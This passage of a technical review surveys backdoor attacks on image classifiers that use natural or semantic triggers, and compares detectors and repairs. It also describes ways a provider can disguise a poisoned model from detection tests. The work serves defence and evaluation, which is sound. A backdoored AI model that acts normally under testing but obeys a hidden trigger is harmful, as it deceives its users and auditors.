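General-purpose cleaning of the test images was less effective. Smoothing, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels left the attack's success rate between 89.8% and 91.0%. The supplement labels these results as being for Chinese signs, but the figures without a defence are identical to those for German signs.

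One method in that test, image quilting, rebuilds a picture from small pieces of other pictures. After quilting, the attack still succeeded 89.1% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 86.3% to 11.4%. With 13 classes, a model that gave almost every quilted picture the target label would produce similar numbers. The 89.1% may therefore show only that the classifier fails on quilted pictures, so it is weak evidence that the reflection survived quilting.

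### Failures and untested cases

Each of the three attack studies tested only some of the defences. A dash in the table marks a defence that the study did not test against its attack.

| Defence | Reflections (Liu and colleagues) | Pairs of objects (Lin and colleagues) | Co-occurring objects (Wenger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Missed on all five datasets | Missed on two tasks, no result on faces | Found the target in 16% of models |
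| ABS | – | Missed on CIFAR-10 | – |
| STRIP | – | – | Found 4% of the poison |
| Activation clustering | – | – | Found 9.7% of the poison |
| Spectral signatures | – | – | Found 65%, with little effect on the attack |
| Removal of a known trigger | Reduced success, greatly on ImageNet | – | – |
| Cutting out or regenerating regions | – | – | – |

Only Neural Cleanse has documented failures against all three kinds of trigger. The case against purifiers that cut out or regenerate parts of a picture rests on how they work. This argument is strong for semantic triggers, but none of these studies measured how often such a purifier happens to remove or distort an umbrella enough to stop a backdoor.

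The results in the table also depend on who ran the tests. Liu, Lin, Wenger and their colleagues were presenting new attacks or poisoned datasets, so they had little reason to spend weeks adjusting a defence to make it work.

### Detecting unusual combinations of features

Ma, Wang and colleagues designed Beatrix for triggers that differ from picture to picture. It compares the internal features of a new picture, especially which features occur together, with those of clean pictures that have the same predicted label.

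A layer of an image network produces many feature maps, called channels, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at every position. Beatrix arranges these values in a matrix v, with one row per channel, and computes the Gram matrix

G = v vᵀ

Each entry of G is computed by multiplying two channels position by position and adding the results. In a layer with four positions, if two channels are both (1, 0, 1, 0), their entry in G is 2. If the second channel were (0, 1, 0, 1), its average would still be 0.5 but the entry would be 0, so a method that compared only averages would miss the difference. Beatrix also raises the values to higher powers before multiplying, which gives more weight to strong activations.

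For each class, Beatrix records the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) of every entry over about 30 clean pictures. A new picture gets a penalty for each entry that lies more than ten MADs from the median, and its score is the average penalty. The defender sets the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of clean pictures, such as 5%, would score above it.

Beatrix did far better than the earlier methods on the two natural-feature triggers that Ma, Wang and colleagues tried. On German traffic signs with Refool reflections, it detected 99.99% of the triggered pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 98.5% at a rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, with an aeroplane and a car as the trigger, it detected 92.11% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also identified the correct target class in both models.

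These results show that the triggered pictures differ from clean ones inside the network, but they do not fully show that Beatrix recognised the backdoor. Lin and colleagues' mixer, which made the composite pictures, leaves a seam between the two halves that ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures lack, and Beatrix may have responded to that seam. A fairer test would include harmless pictures with the same seam. Similarly, a camera behind a windscreen records many harmless reflections, and a detector that flagged them all would be of little use.

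False alarms matter even if the detection rates hold. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures contain the pair of objects. At the rates measured on CIFAR-10, Beatrix would flag about nine of them and raise roughly 500 false alarms. The defender would need another way to sort the flagged pictures, such as Beatrix's second step, which looks for a class whose flagged and unflagged pictures have clearly different features.

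Ma, Wang and colleagues tested Beatrix against a backdoor trained to resist it. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix's detection rate fell to 40.5% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the model's accuracy on clean images also fell, to 69.5%, which a customer would notice. That backdoor used artificial triggers, so the trade-off between evading detection and keeping accuracy could differ for a pair of real objects.

Lin and colleagues' own check, which counts a model's predictions on randomly mixed pairs of images, separated four clean CIFAR-10 models from six backdoored ones. However, the defender had to mix the images in the same way as the attacker, and the check was too slow for the face model, taking over 11 hours. It also tests only pairs, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with three or more objects.

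EX-RAY addresses false alarms caused by features such as antlers. A Purdue University thesis, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, calls the underlying idea symmetric feature differencing. The scanner obtains a candidate trigger by inversion, then compares the features it excites with the features that normally distinguish the original class from the target class. If the candidate turns horses into deer by adding antlers, the two sets match and the weakness is probably natural, but they do not match if it turns horses into birds by adding an aeroplane and a car.

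That comparison suits composite triggers better than a size test, because an aeroplane and a car don't normally indicate "bird", however many pixels they occupy. But EX-RAY still depends on inversion producing a candidate that resembles the trigger. If the search finds bird-like features first, the backdoor will look like a natural weakness.

### Searching in feature space

A defender can also change what the inversion searches for, rather than improve the test that follows it. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods fail because they limit the trigger's size in pixels and expect a static pattern. A change of image style, such as DFST's sunset, satisfies neither condition. Their method, FeatureRE, therefore constrains the network's internal features, which a style change may shift consistently even if it alters every pixel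 differently in each picture.

Two later methods extend this approach. UNICORN also searches for the space in which the trigger operates, so the same procedure can recover a patch, a colour filter or a distortion. BTI-DBF first finds the features the model needs for its ordinary task, then looks for a change to the image that leaves those features intact but disturbs the rest.

BTI-DBF seems well suited to a trigger that is foreign to the task, such as a reflection. It is less suited to a composite trigger, such as an aeroplane and a car together, because the model also needs its aeroplane and car features for ordinary classification. A search that keeps those features fixed may be unable to recreate the combination. FeatureRE does not depend on separating the trigger's features from those used for ordinary classification, but it has to find a way to alter the picture that moves the features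 in the right direction, and adding a realistic pair of jeans is harder than changing a picture's colours.

These predictions are based on how the methods are designed. Liu, Lin, Wenger, Ma and their colleagues did not test FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF on reflections, pairs or co-occurring objects, so their results don't show that any of the three methods fails on those triggers. The closest case that Wang, Mei and colleagues considered is style changes, which are still made with software.

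### When a repair leaves another way in

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually retrains the model on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues set aside 10% of the clean German traffic-sign data for this retraining. Their reflection attack still had a success rate above 60% after 15 passes through that data. The success rate of the attack with computed perturbations fell from 78% to 20% after one pass, and that of the attack with stripes fell from 73% to 25% after four.

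They attribute the difference to reflections being a natural and fundamental kind of feature. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that they retrained only the last layer, so the earlier layers that had learned to detect reflections did not change. This light repair was inadequate, but a more thorough one might still work. FT-SAM later removed the generated colour triggers of Xu and colleagues almost completely.

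Another defense, pruning, deletes neurons from the network. Removing 60% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer cut the perturbation attack's success rate to 8.3%, and removing 50% cut the stripe attack's to 16.5%. The reflection attack's success rate stayed much higher until about 80% of the neurons were gone.

A falling success rate can also give false comfort. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues repaired models and then looked for alternative triggers, meaning other changes to a picture that move its features in the backdoor direction. For each picture x, they searched for a small alteration that maximises

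−(loss for the target label) + β × (φ(x) · d)

where φ(x) is the list of internal features, d is the backdoor direction and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards any change that produces the target label. The second favours changes that produce it in the same way as the original trigger.

BAN and NAD, two published repairs tested on CIFAR-10, both retrain the model. BAN does this while perturbing the model's neurons in the most harmful way it can find, and NAD trains the model to match the attention maps of a clean "teacher" network.

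| Repair | Original trigger after repair | Alternative triggers after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8% to 21% | 74% to 87% |
| NAD | 7% to 10% | 63% to 85% |

Both repairs had worked by the usual measure, since a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. Abad and colleagues also retrained models on correctly labeled pictures that contained the original trigger. This usually stopped the original trigger, but alternative triggers often remained effective. Retraining on the alternative triggers did not solve the problem either, since they still worked more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 for three of the four kinds of attack.

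The evidence that the backdoor itself survived is weaker than these figures suggest. The search could change each pixel by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it computed a new change for every picture. Such changes often fool clean networks too. On an unrepaired model with a patch backdoor, an ordinary search that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the search that used it. In the main experiments, Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original trigger. Running the full search on a clean model would show how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor rather than from the general fragility of image classifiers.

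If the finding extends from the study's artificial triggers to natural ones, a model that no longer responds to jeans could still have a usable backdoor. Abad and colleagues point out that the finding could also help defenders, who would not need to reconstruct the jeans because any change that reached the same internal features would reveal the backdoor. Neural Cleanse's poor results suggest that such a change is hard to find when one small pattern has to work on every picture, but Abad and colleagues' search does not require the change to be small or the same for every picture.

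## Detecting a backdoor by comparison with clean models

A defender who can train clean models can compare a suspect model with them. Berta and colleagues build a detector on this idea. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and asks a company to train a classifier. The authority supplies the data and specifies the network design and training settings, so it knows what a clean model should look like.

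The authority can't check a model by retraining it and expecting identical weights, because parallel computing and rounding errors make two runs of the same program differ slightly. A dishonest provider could blame this variation for differences caused by a backdoor, so the authority has to learn how much clean models normally differ. Berta and colleagues train 14 clean models from different random starting points, and 14 poisoned models, each with pictures of an unrelated class added to one ordinary class of its training data.

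### From pictures to a verdict

To compare two models, the authority shows both of them the same set of pictures. For each picture, it takes the logits z₁ and z₂ from the two models and calculates the cosine distance

1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

Suppose one three-class model gives the logits (6, 2, 3) and another gives (3, 6, 2). Both vectors have length 7 and their dot product is 36, so the cosine distance between them is 1 − 36/49 = 0.27. If the second model had given (12, 4, 6), the distance would be zero, because only the proportions between the logits matter.

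The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these values over all the pictures. A few large disagreements raise the standard deviation considerably but would barely change a median. The suspect model's score is the median of its distances from the clean models. The poisoned models are used only to set the threshold. If the clean models in the pool scored between 0.04 and 0.06 and the poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.15, the threshold would be 0.075, halfway between 0.06 and 0.09.

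When the scores overlap, the authority picks the threshold with the highest value of Youden's J:

J = (share of poisoned models detected) + (share of clean models passed) − 1

A perfect detector has a J of 1, and guessing gives about 0. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, the detector's accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so a J of 0.86 on 28 models means it classified 26 of them (93%) correctly.

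### Results on 28 models

Berta and colleagues tested each model in turn, using the other 27 to set the threshold. They measured distance with several sets of pictures: the ordinary test set, the training set, random noise, test pictures with adversarial changes, and "inverted" pictures generated from the suspect model.

They compared their method with several others. K-Arm is a form of trigger inversion that concentrates its search on the most promising classes. SCALE-UP multiplies a picture's pixel values and checks whether the predicted class stays the same, as it tends to when the picture contains a conventional trigger. SODA, from *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024), looks for a class that depends on an unusual set of neurons. ModelDiff also measures the distance between models, so it benefited from the same 28 models.

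The table gives J for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. "Standard" means ordinary training, and the fractions mean adversarial training against changes of up to 4 or 8 per pixel on a 0 to 255 scale. For SCALE-UP and EX-RAY, the table shows the best result in each setting.

| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
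|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Distance on adversarial pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Distance on inverted pictures | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Distance on training pictures | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Distance on random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
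| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EX-RAY | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

K-Arm's score of −0.07 means it gave 13 correct answers out of 28, one fewer than guessing would average. Like Neural Cleanse, it probably failed because there was no small trigger to find.

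The comparison gives the distance methods an advantage, because K-Arm, SODA and EX-RAY don't use reference models or the full training data. ModelDiff matched the best result in one column and came close in two others, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from having clean models to compare with, whichever distance the authority uses.

The groups of models are also small. Berta and colleagues calculate that a perfect score on 28 models is compatible with a true J as low as 0.80, and a score of 0.86 with one as low as 0.58. They chose cosine distance and standard deviation after trying 100 combinations of picture set, distance and summary statistic on four of these six groups, so the best scores are probably a little too high.

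### Why ask for adversarial training

Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority request adversarial training because it usually made clean and poisoned models easier to separate. They don't explain why. One plausible reason is that ordinary training lets a network rely on faint pixel patterns that depend partly on its random starting point. Adversarial training reduces this reliance, so clean models should resemble one another more closely and a poisoned one should stand out.

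The evidence for the recommendation is moderate. With test pictures, switching from standard training to adversarial training at 4/255 raised J from 0.86 to 1.00 on both datasets, which means two more models were judged correctly on each. On Imagenette, the gain disappeared at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models were also trained on a million extra generated pictures, which may account for part of the improvement.

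### Other networks and faces

With standard training, the method also worked on several other network designs. On CIFAR-10 test pictures, J was 1.00 for both a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, and 0.86 for ConvNeXt.

Results on other kinds of pictures were weaker:

| Pictures used for the distance | Dog breeds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Inverted | 0.57 | 0.07 |
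| Training | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.07 | −0.43 |

The face models recognised 100 people, and the backdoor made them identify a stranger as one of those people. The best score, 0.71, means that 24 of 28 models were judged correctly, but it was obtained with the training pictures, which gave poor results on dog breeds. Berta and colleagues reply that the authority can choose both the task and the pictures. That is fair, since the authority can first try the options on its own models. However, it would be choosing options that detect its own backdoors, and the provider's may differ.

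Poisoning more classes made detection easier. When every class in CIFAR-10 had its own backdoor, J was 1.00 with every picture set except random noise. SODA scored only 0.14 and 0.21, because it looks for one class that differs from the rest.

### A provider that knows the test

A provider that knows how the authority measures distance can train a poisoned model to imitate a clean one. In Berta and colleagues' version of this attack, the provider first trains a clean model, copies its weights and continues training to minimise

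α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (cosine distance from the clean model's logits)

The second term applies only to ordinary pictures, so the model can still give the target label to backdoor pictures. A small α hides the backdoor better but makes it harder to activate.

Inverted pictures proved their worth here. To make one, the authority starts with a real training picture, say of a horse, and takes its internal features h from the suspect model. It then looks for new features ĥ that minimise

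0.1 × (cosine similarity of h and ĥ) − (probability of "horse" given ĥ)

The result is a set of features that the model classifies as a horse with high confidence, even though they differ from the real horse's features. A generator network then produces a picture with those features. For a model whose "horse" class also contained fruit and vegetables, the generated pictures looked like fruit. A clean model responds to such pictures very differently, even if both models classify ordinary photographs the same way.

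For models whose backdoor still worked at least 25% of the time, inverted pictures gave the most stable results, and their advantage was clearest when α was low. The threshold also transferred well, so an authority that had trained only ordinary poisoned models could still detect most of the disguised ones.

In a final test on Imagenette, the authority had to judge 25 clean models, 10 models with ordinary backdoors and 15 models with disguised ones. Its own collection now also included disguised backdoors.

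| Method | J, 28 reference models | J, 180 reference models | Correct out of 50, 180 reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pictures | 0.68 | 0.72 | 43 |
| Test pictures | 0.39 | 0.48 | 37 |
| ULP | – | 0.28 | 32 |

ULP trains a second classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones, and normally needs more than 1,000 examples. K-Arm and EX-RAY, which use no reference models, did about as well as guessing.

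This test included only disguised models with an α of 0.5 or more, so it left out the most heavily disguised ones. The authority also has to choose which pictures to use. Test pictures work best against a provider that makes no effort to hide, and inverted pictures work best against one that does. However, inverted pictures scored only 0.07 on faces and 0.21 on ConvNeXt. Those models had standard training, which is another reason to request adversarial training.

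### What the authority needs, and what it learns

The method requires the clean training data and the full training recipe, so it can't be used on models from a service that trains on its own private data, or on most models that people download. It takes about 100 times as much compute as training one model, but far less than the strongest-feature detector, which required training 100,000 networks. The authority can reuse the threshold as long as the task stays secret.

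A high score shows that the provider didn't follow the recipe, but the provider may have cut training short to save money rather than planted a backdoor. A low score applies only to the model that the authority ordered. A provider that suspects a test can deliver a clean model and keep poisoning other customers' models.

False accusations would be a problem if few providers cheated. Suppose the authority tests 100 providers, two of which insert backdoors. A method that correctly judges 93% of both cheating and honest providers would probably catch both cheaters and wrongly accuse about seven of the other 98.

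The largest uncertainty is whether the method works for narrower triggers. Each poisoned CIFAR-10 model had learned from 2,500 pictures of an unfamiliar kind, such as fruit. The ordinary test set contains no fruit, so when the method succeeds with test pictures, it must be detecting side effects of the poisoning on the model's answers to normal pictures. The attacker in the green-car experiment had only 27 pictures, which would probably cause much smaller side effects.

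The direct effect would be small as well. Suppose the distances between two clean models over 10,000 test pictures have a standard deviation of 0.05. If a backdoor added 1 to the distance on six green cars, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.056. Whether the authority could detect this increase depends on how much clean models vary. Berta and colleagues didn't test a backdoor of this kind or one based on a pair of objects.

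### SODA and the neurons behind each class

Sun and colleagues designed SODA to detect backdoors such as one that makes a model classify green cars as frogs. They assume the defender has access to the weights of one suspect model and a small set of clean pictures, which need not contain the trigger. The idea is that neurons responding to "green" and "wheels" contribute to "frog" instead of "car" in a poisoned model.

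SODA measures the contribution of each neuron in the last hidden layer by changing its value and recording the effect on each class. For neuron x and class c, the causal attribution is

|E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)]|, with x′ = ax + b

Here y_c is the logit of class c, E is an average over clean pictures, and "do" means that the defender sets the neuron's value directly. Sun and colleagues use a = b = 1, which adds 1 to the neuron's value. The added constant matters because a neuron that responds to the trigger may be inactive on every clean picture.

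If the logits are a linear function of these neurons, as in most image classifiers, adding 1 to a neuron changes each logit by the weight that connects the two. The attribution is then the size of that weight, regardless of which pictures are used, so this part of the causal analysis amounts to comparing the weights of the last layer.

The defender then calculates how closely each class's pattern of attributions correlates with the average pattern of the other classes. An unusually low correlation suggests a target class. In one model, an attacker had relabelled pictures of the digit 8 on a blue background as 3. From lowest to highest, the correlations for the ten digits were:

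| Digit | 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The median is 0.68 and the median absolute deviation is 0.035. The formula used for Neural Cleanse gives 3 an anomaly index of 0.23 / (1.4826 × 0.035) = 4.4, well above the usual threshold of 2. The next highest index is 1.5, for 8.

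SODA looks for clean pictures that produce an unusually high logit for the target class, to find the class that the attacker relabelled. An 8 looks a little like a 3, and its shape helped the model learn the false rule. Pictures of 8 gave the highest logit for "3", at 1.67, but pictures of 5 were close behind at 1.08. The anomaly index for 8 is only 1.6, so this step seems to need a more lenient threshold.

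### Why SODA's results differ so much

Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 models, 14 of them with backdoors. The triggers included green cars, plaid shirts and kangaroos on grass. SODA judged all 21 models correctly, for a J of 1.00, and named the right pair of classes every time. Only seven of the models were clean, though, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 35%.

Other detectors did much worse on the same models. K-Arm flagged seven of the 14 backdoored models, always with at least one wrong class, and three of the seven clean ones, for a J of 0.07. EX-RAY gave a probability above one half to nine of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. Its J was 0.64, far better than its 0.21 on Imagenette.

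In Berta and colleagues' retest, SODA's J fell to 0.07 on CIFAR-10 models with standard training, even with the best of its recommended settings. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because the backdoors differ. Sun and colleagues relabelled rare pictures from one of the model's own classes. Berta and colleagues added pictures from outside all ten classes, so there was no relabelled class to find, and the model had to learn features for the poisoned class that no other class used. The retest shows that SODA doesn't detect every kind of semantic backdoor. It doesn't show how well SODA detects backdoors triggered by green cars, and Sun and colleagues' experiments don't show how well the mystery-shopping method would detect them.

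Sun and colleagues also tried to evade SODA by training a model to keep its last-layer activity uniform across pictures. The backdoor escaped detection only when this goal had at least 80% of the weight in training, and accuracy then fell to 21% or less. At a weight of 70%, accuracy was 77% and SODA detected the backdoor. They tested only one trigger and one way of hiding the backdoor, so a better way may exist.

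SODA can also repair a model by adjusting the weights of the suspicious neurons. This lowered the attack success rate to zero on all 14 models and reduced clean accuracy by about two percentage points on average. Some of these rates come from very few pictures. For green cars, the changes reported for other repairs are multiples of one seventh, which implies about seven test pictures.

### Searching with known types of trigger

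*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a defender who can't see inside the model but has a few clean pictures and a list of trigger types, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters and warping. For each class, the program starts with a random trigger of one type and makes small changes to it. It keeps the changes that make the trigger more successful, and occasionally one that makes it less successful, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

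The ordinary success rate is a poor guide for this search, because it changes only when a picture's predicted class flips. The program instead maximises the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other, and λ controls how sharply the score changes. A trigger that raises the target's probability from 10% to 30% then counts as progress even if no prediction has changed yet.

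Most of the tests used artificial triggers. In the exception, a picture of a ram activated the backdoor only if the ram stood in a green meadow. The table includes *FreeEagle* (2023), a detector that needs no pictures because it works with artificial internal features. The values of J are calculated from the two rates.

| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
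| DeBackdoor | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| FreeEagle | 62% | 5% | 0.57 |
| ABS | 31% | 1% | 0.30 |
| STRIP | 8% | 5% | 0.03 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0% | 3% | −0.03 |

Surprisingly, a search through patches and filters can expose a backdoor triggered by a meadow. A blended pattern or filter may have turned the background green. Popovic and colleagues also found that training a complicated backdoor into a model often makes it respond to simpler triggers too, and the search may have found one of those.

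A meadow is a large area of nearly uniform colour, so it is probably one of the easier natural triggers to imitate. Jeans or a second person would be harder, but the meadow was the only semantic trigger in the study. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until somebody adds a suitable template.

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) planted backdoors in image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. The backdoors respond to a concept instead of a fixed pattern, and two detectors for image encoders, SSL-Cleanse and DECREE, did not detect them reliably.

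### Repair once the target is known

A detector that identifies the target class also makes repair easier. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) describes PGBD, which averages the model's internal features over clean pictures of each class and calculates the direction from each average to the target class's average. It then retrains the model with a penalty for movement in those directions. PGBD had some success against the generated colour triggers of Xu and colleagues.

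The researchers tested it on face recognisers with three triggers. The sunglasses were real, but the tattoos and masks came from Snapchat filters.

| Trigger | Attack success before | After FT-SAM | After PGBD | Clean accuracy before | After FT-SAM | After PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.2% | 26.0% | 5.0% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 71.7% |
| Tattoo | 72.1% | 9.2% | 2.4% | 78.4% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
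| Mask | 99.7% | 48.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% | 75.9% | 63.5% |

PGBD weakened all three backdoors more than FT-SAM did, but for the sunglasses backdoor it lowered clean accuracy by almost 22 percentage points. A face recogniser that misidentifies more than one person in four is of little use, so an owner with clean data and enough resources would do better to retrain from scratch.
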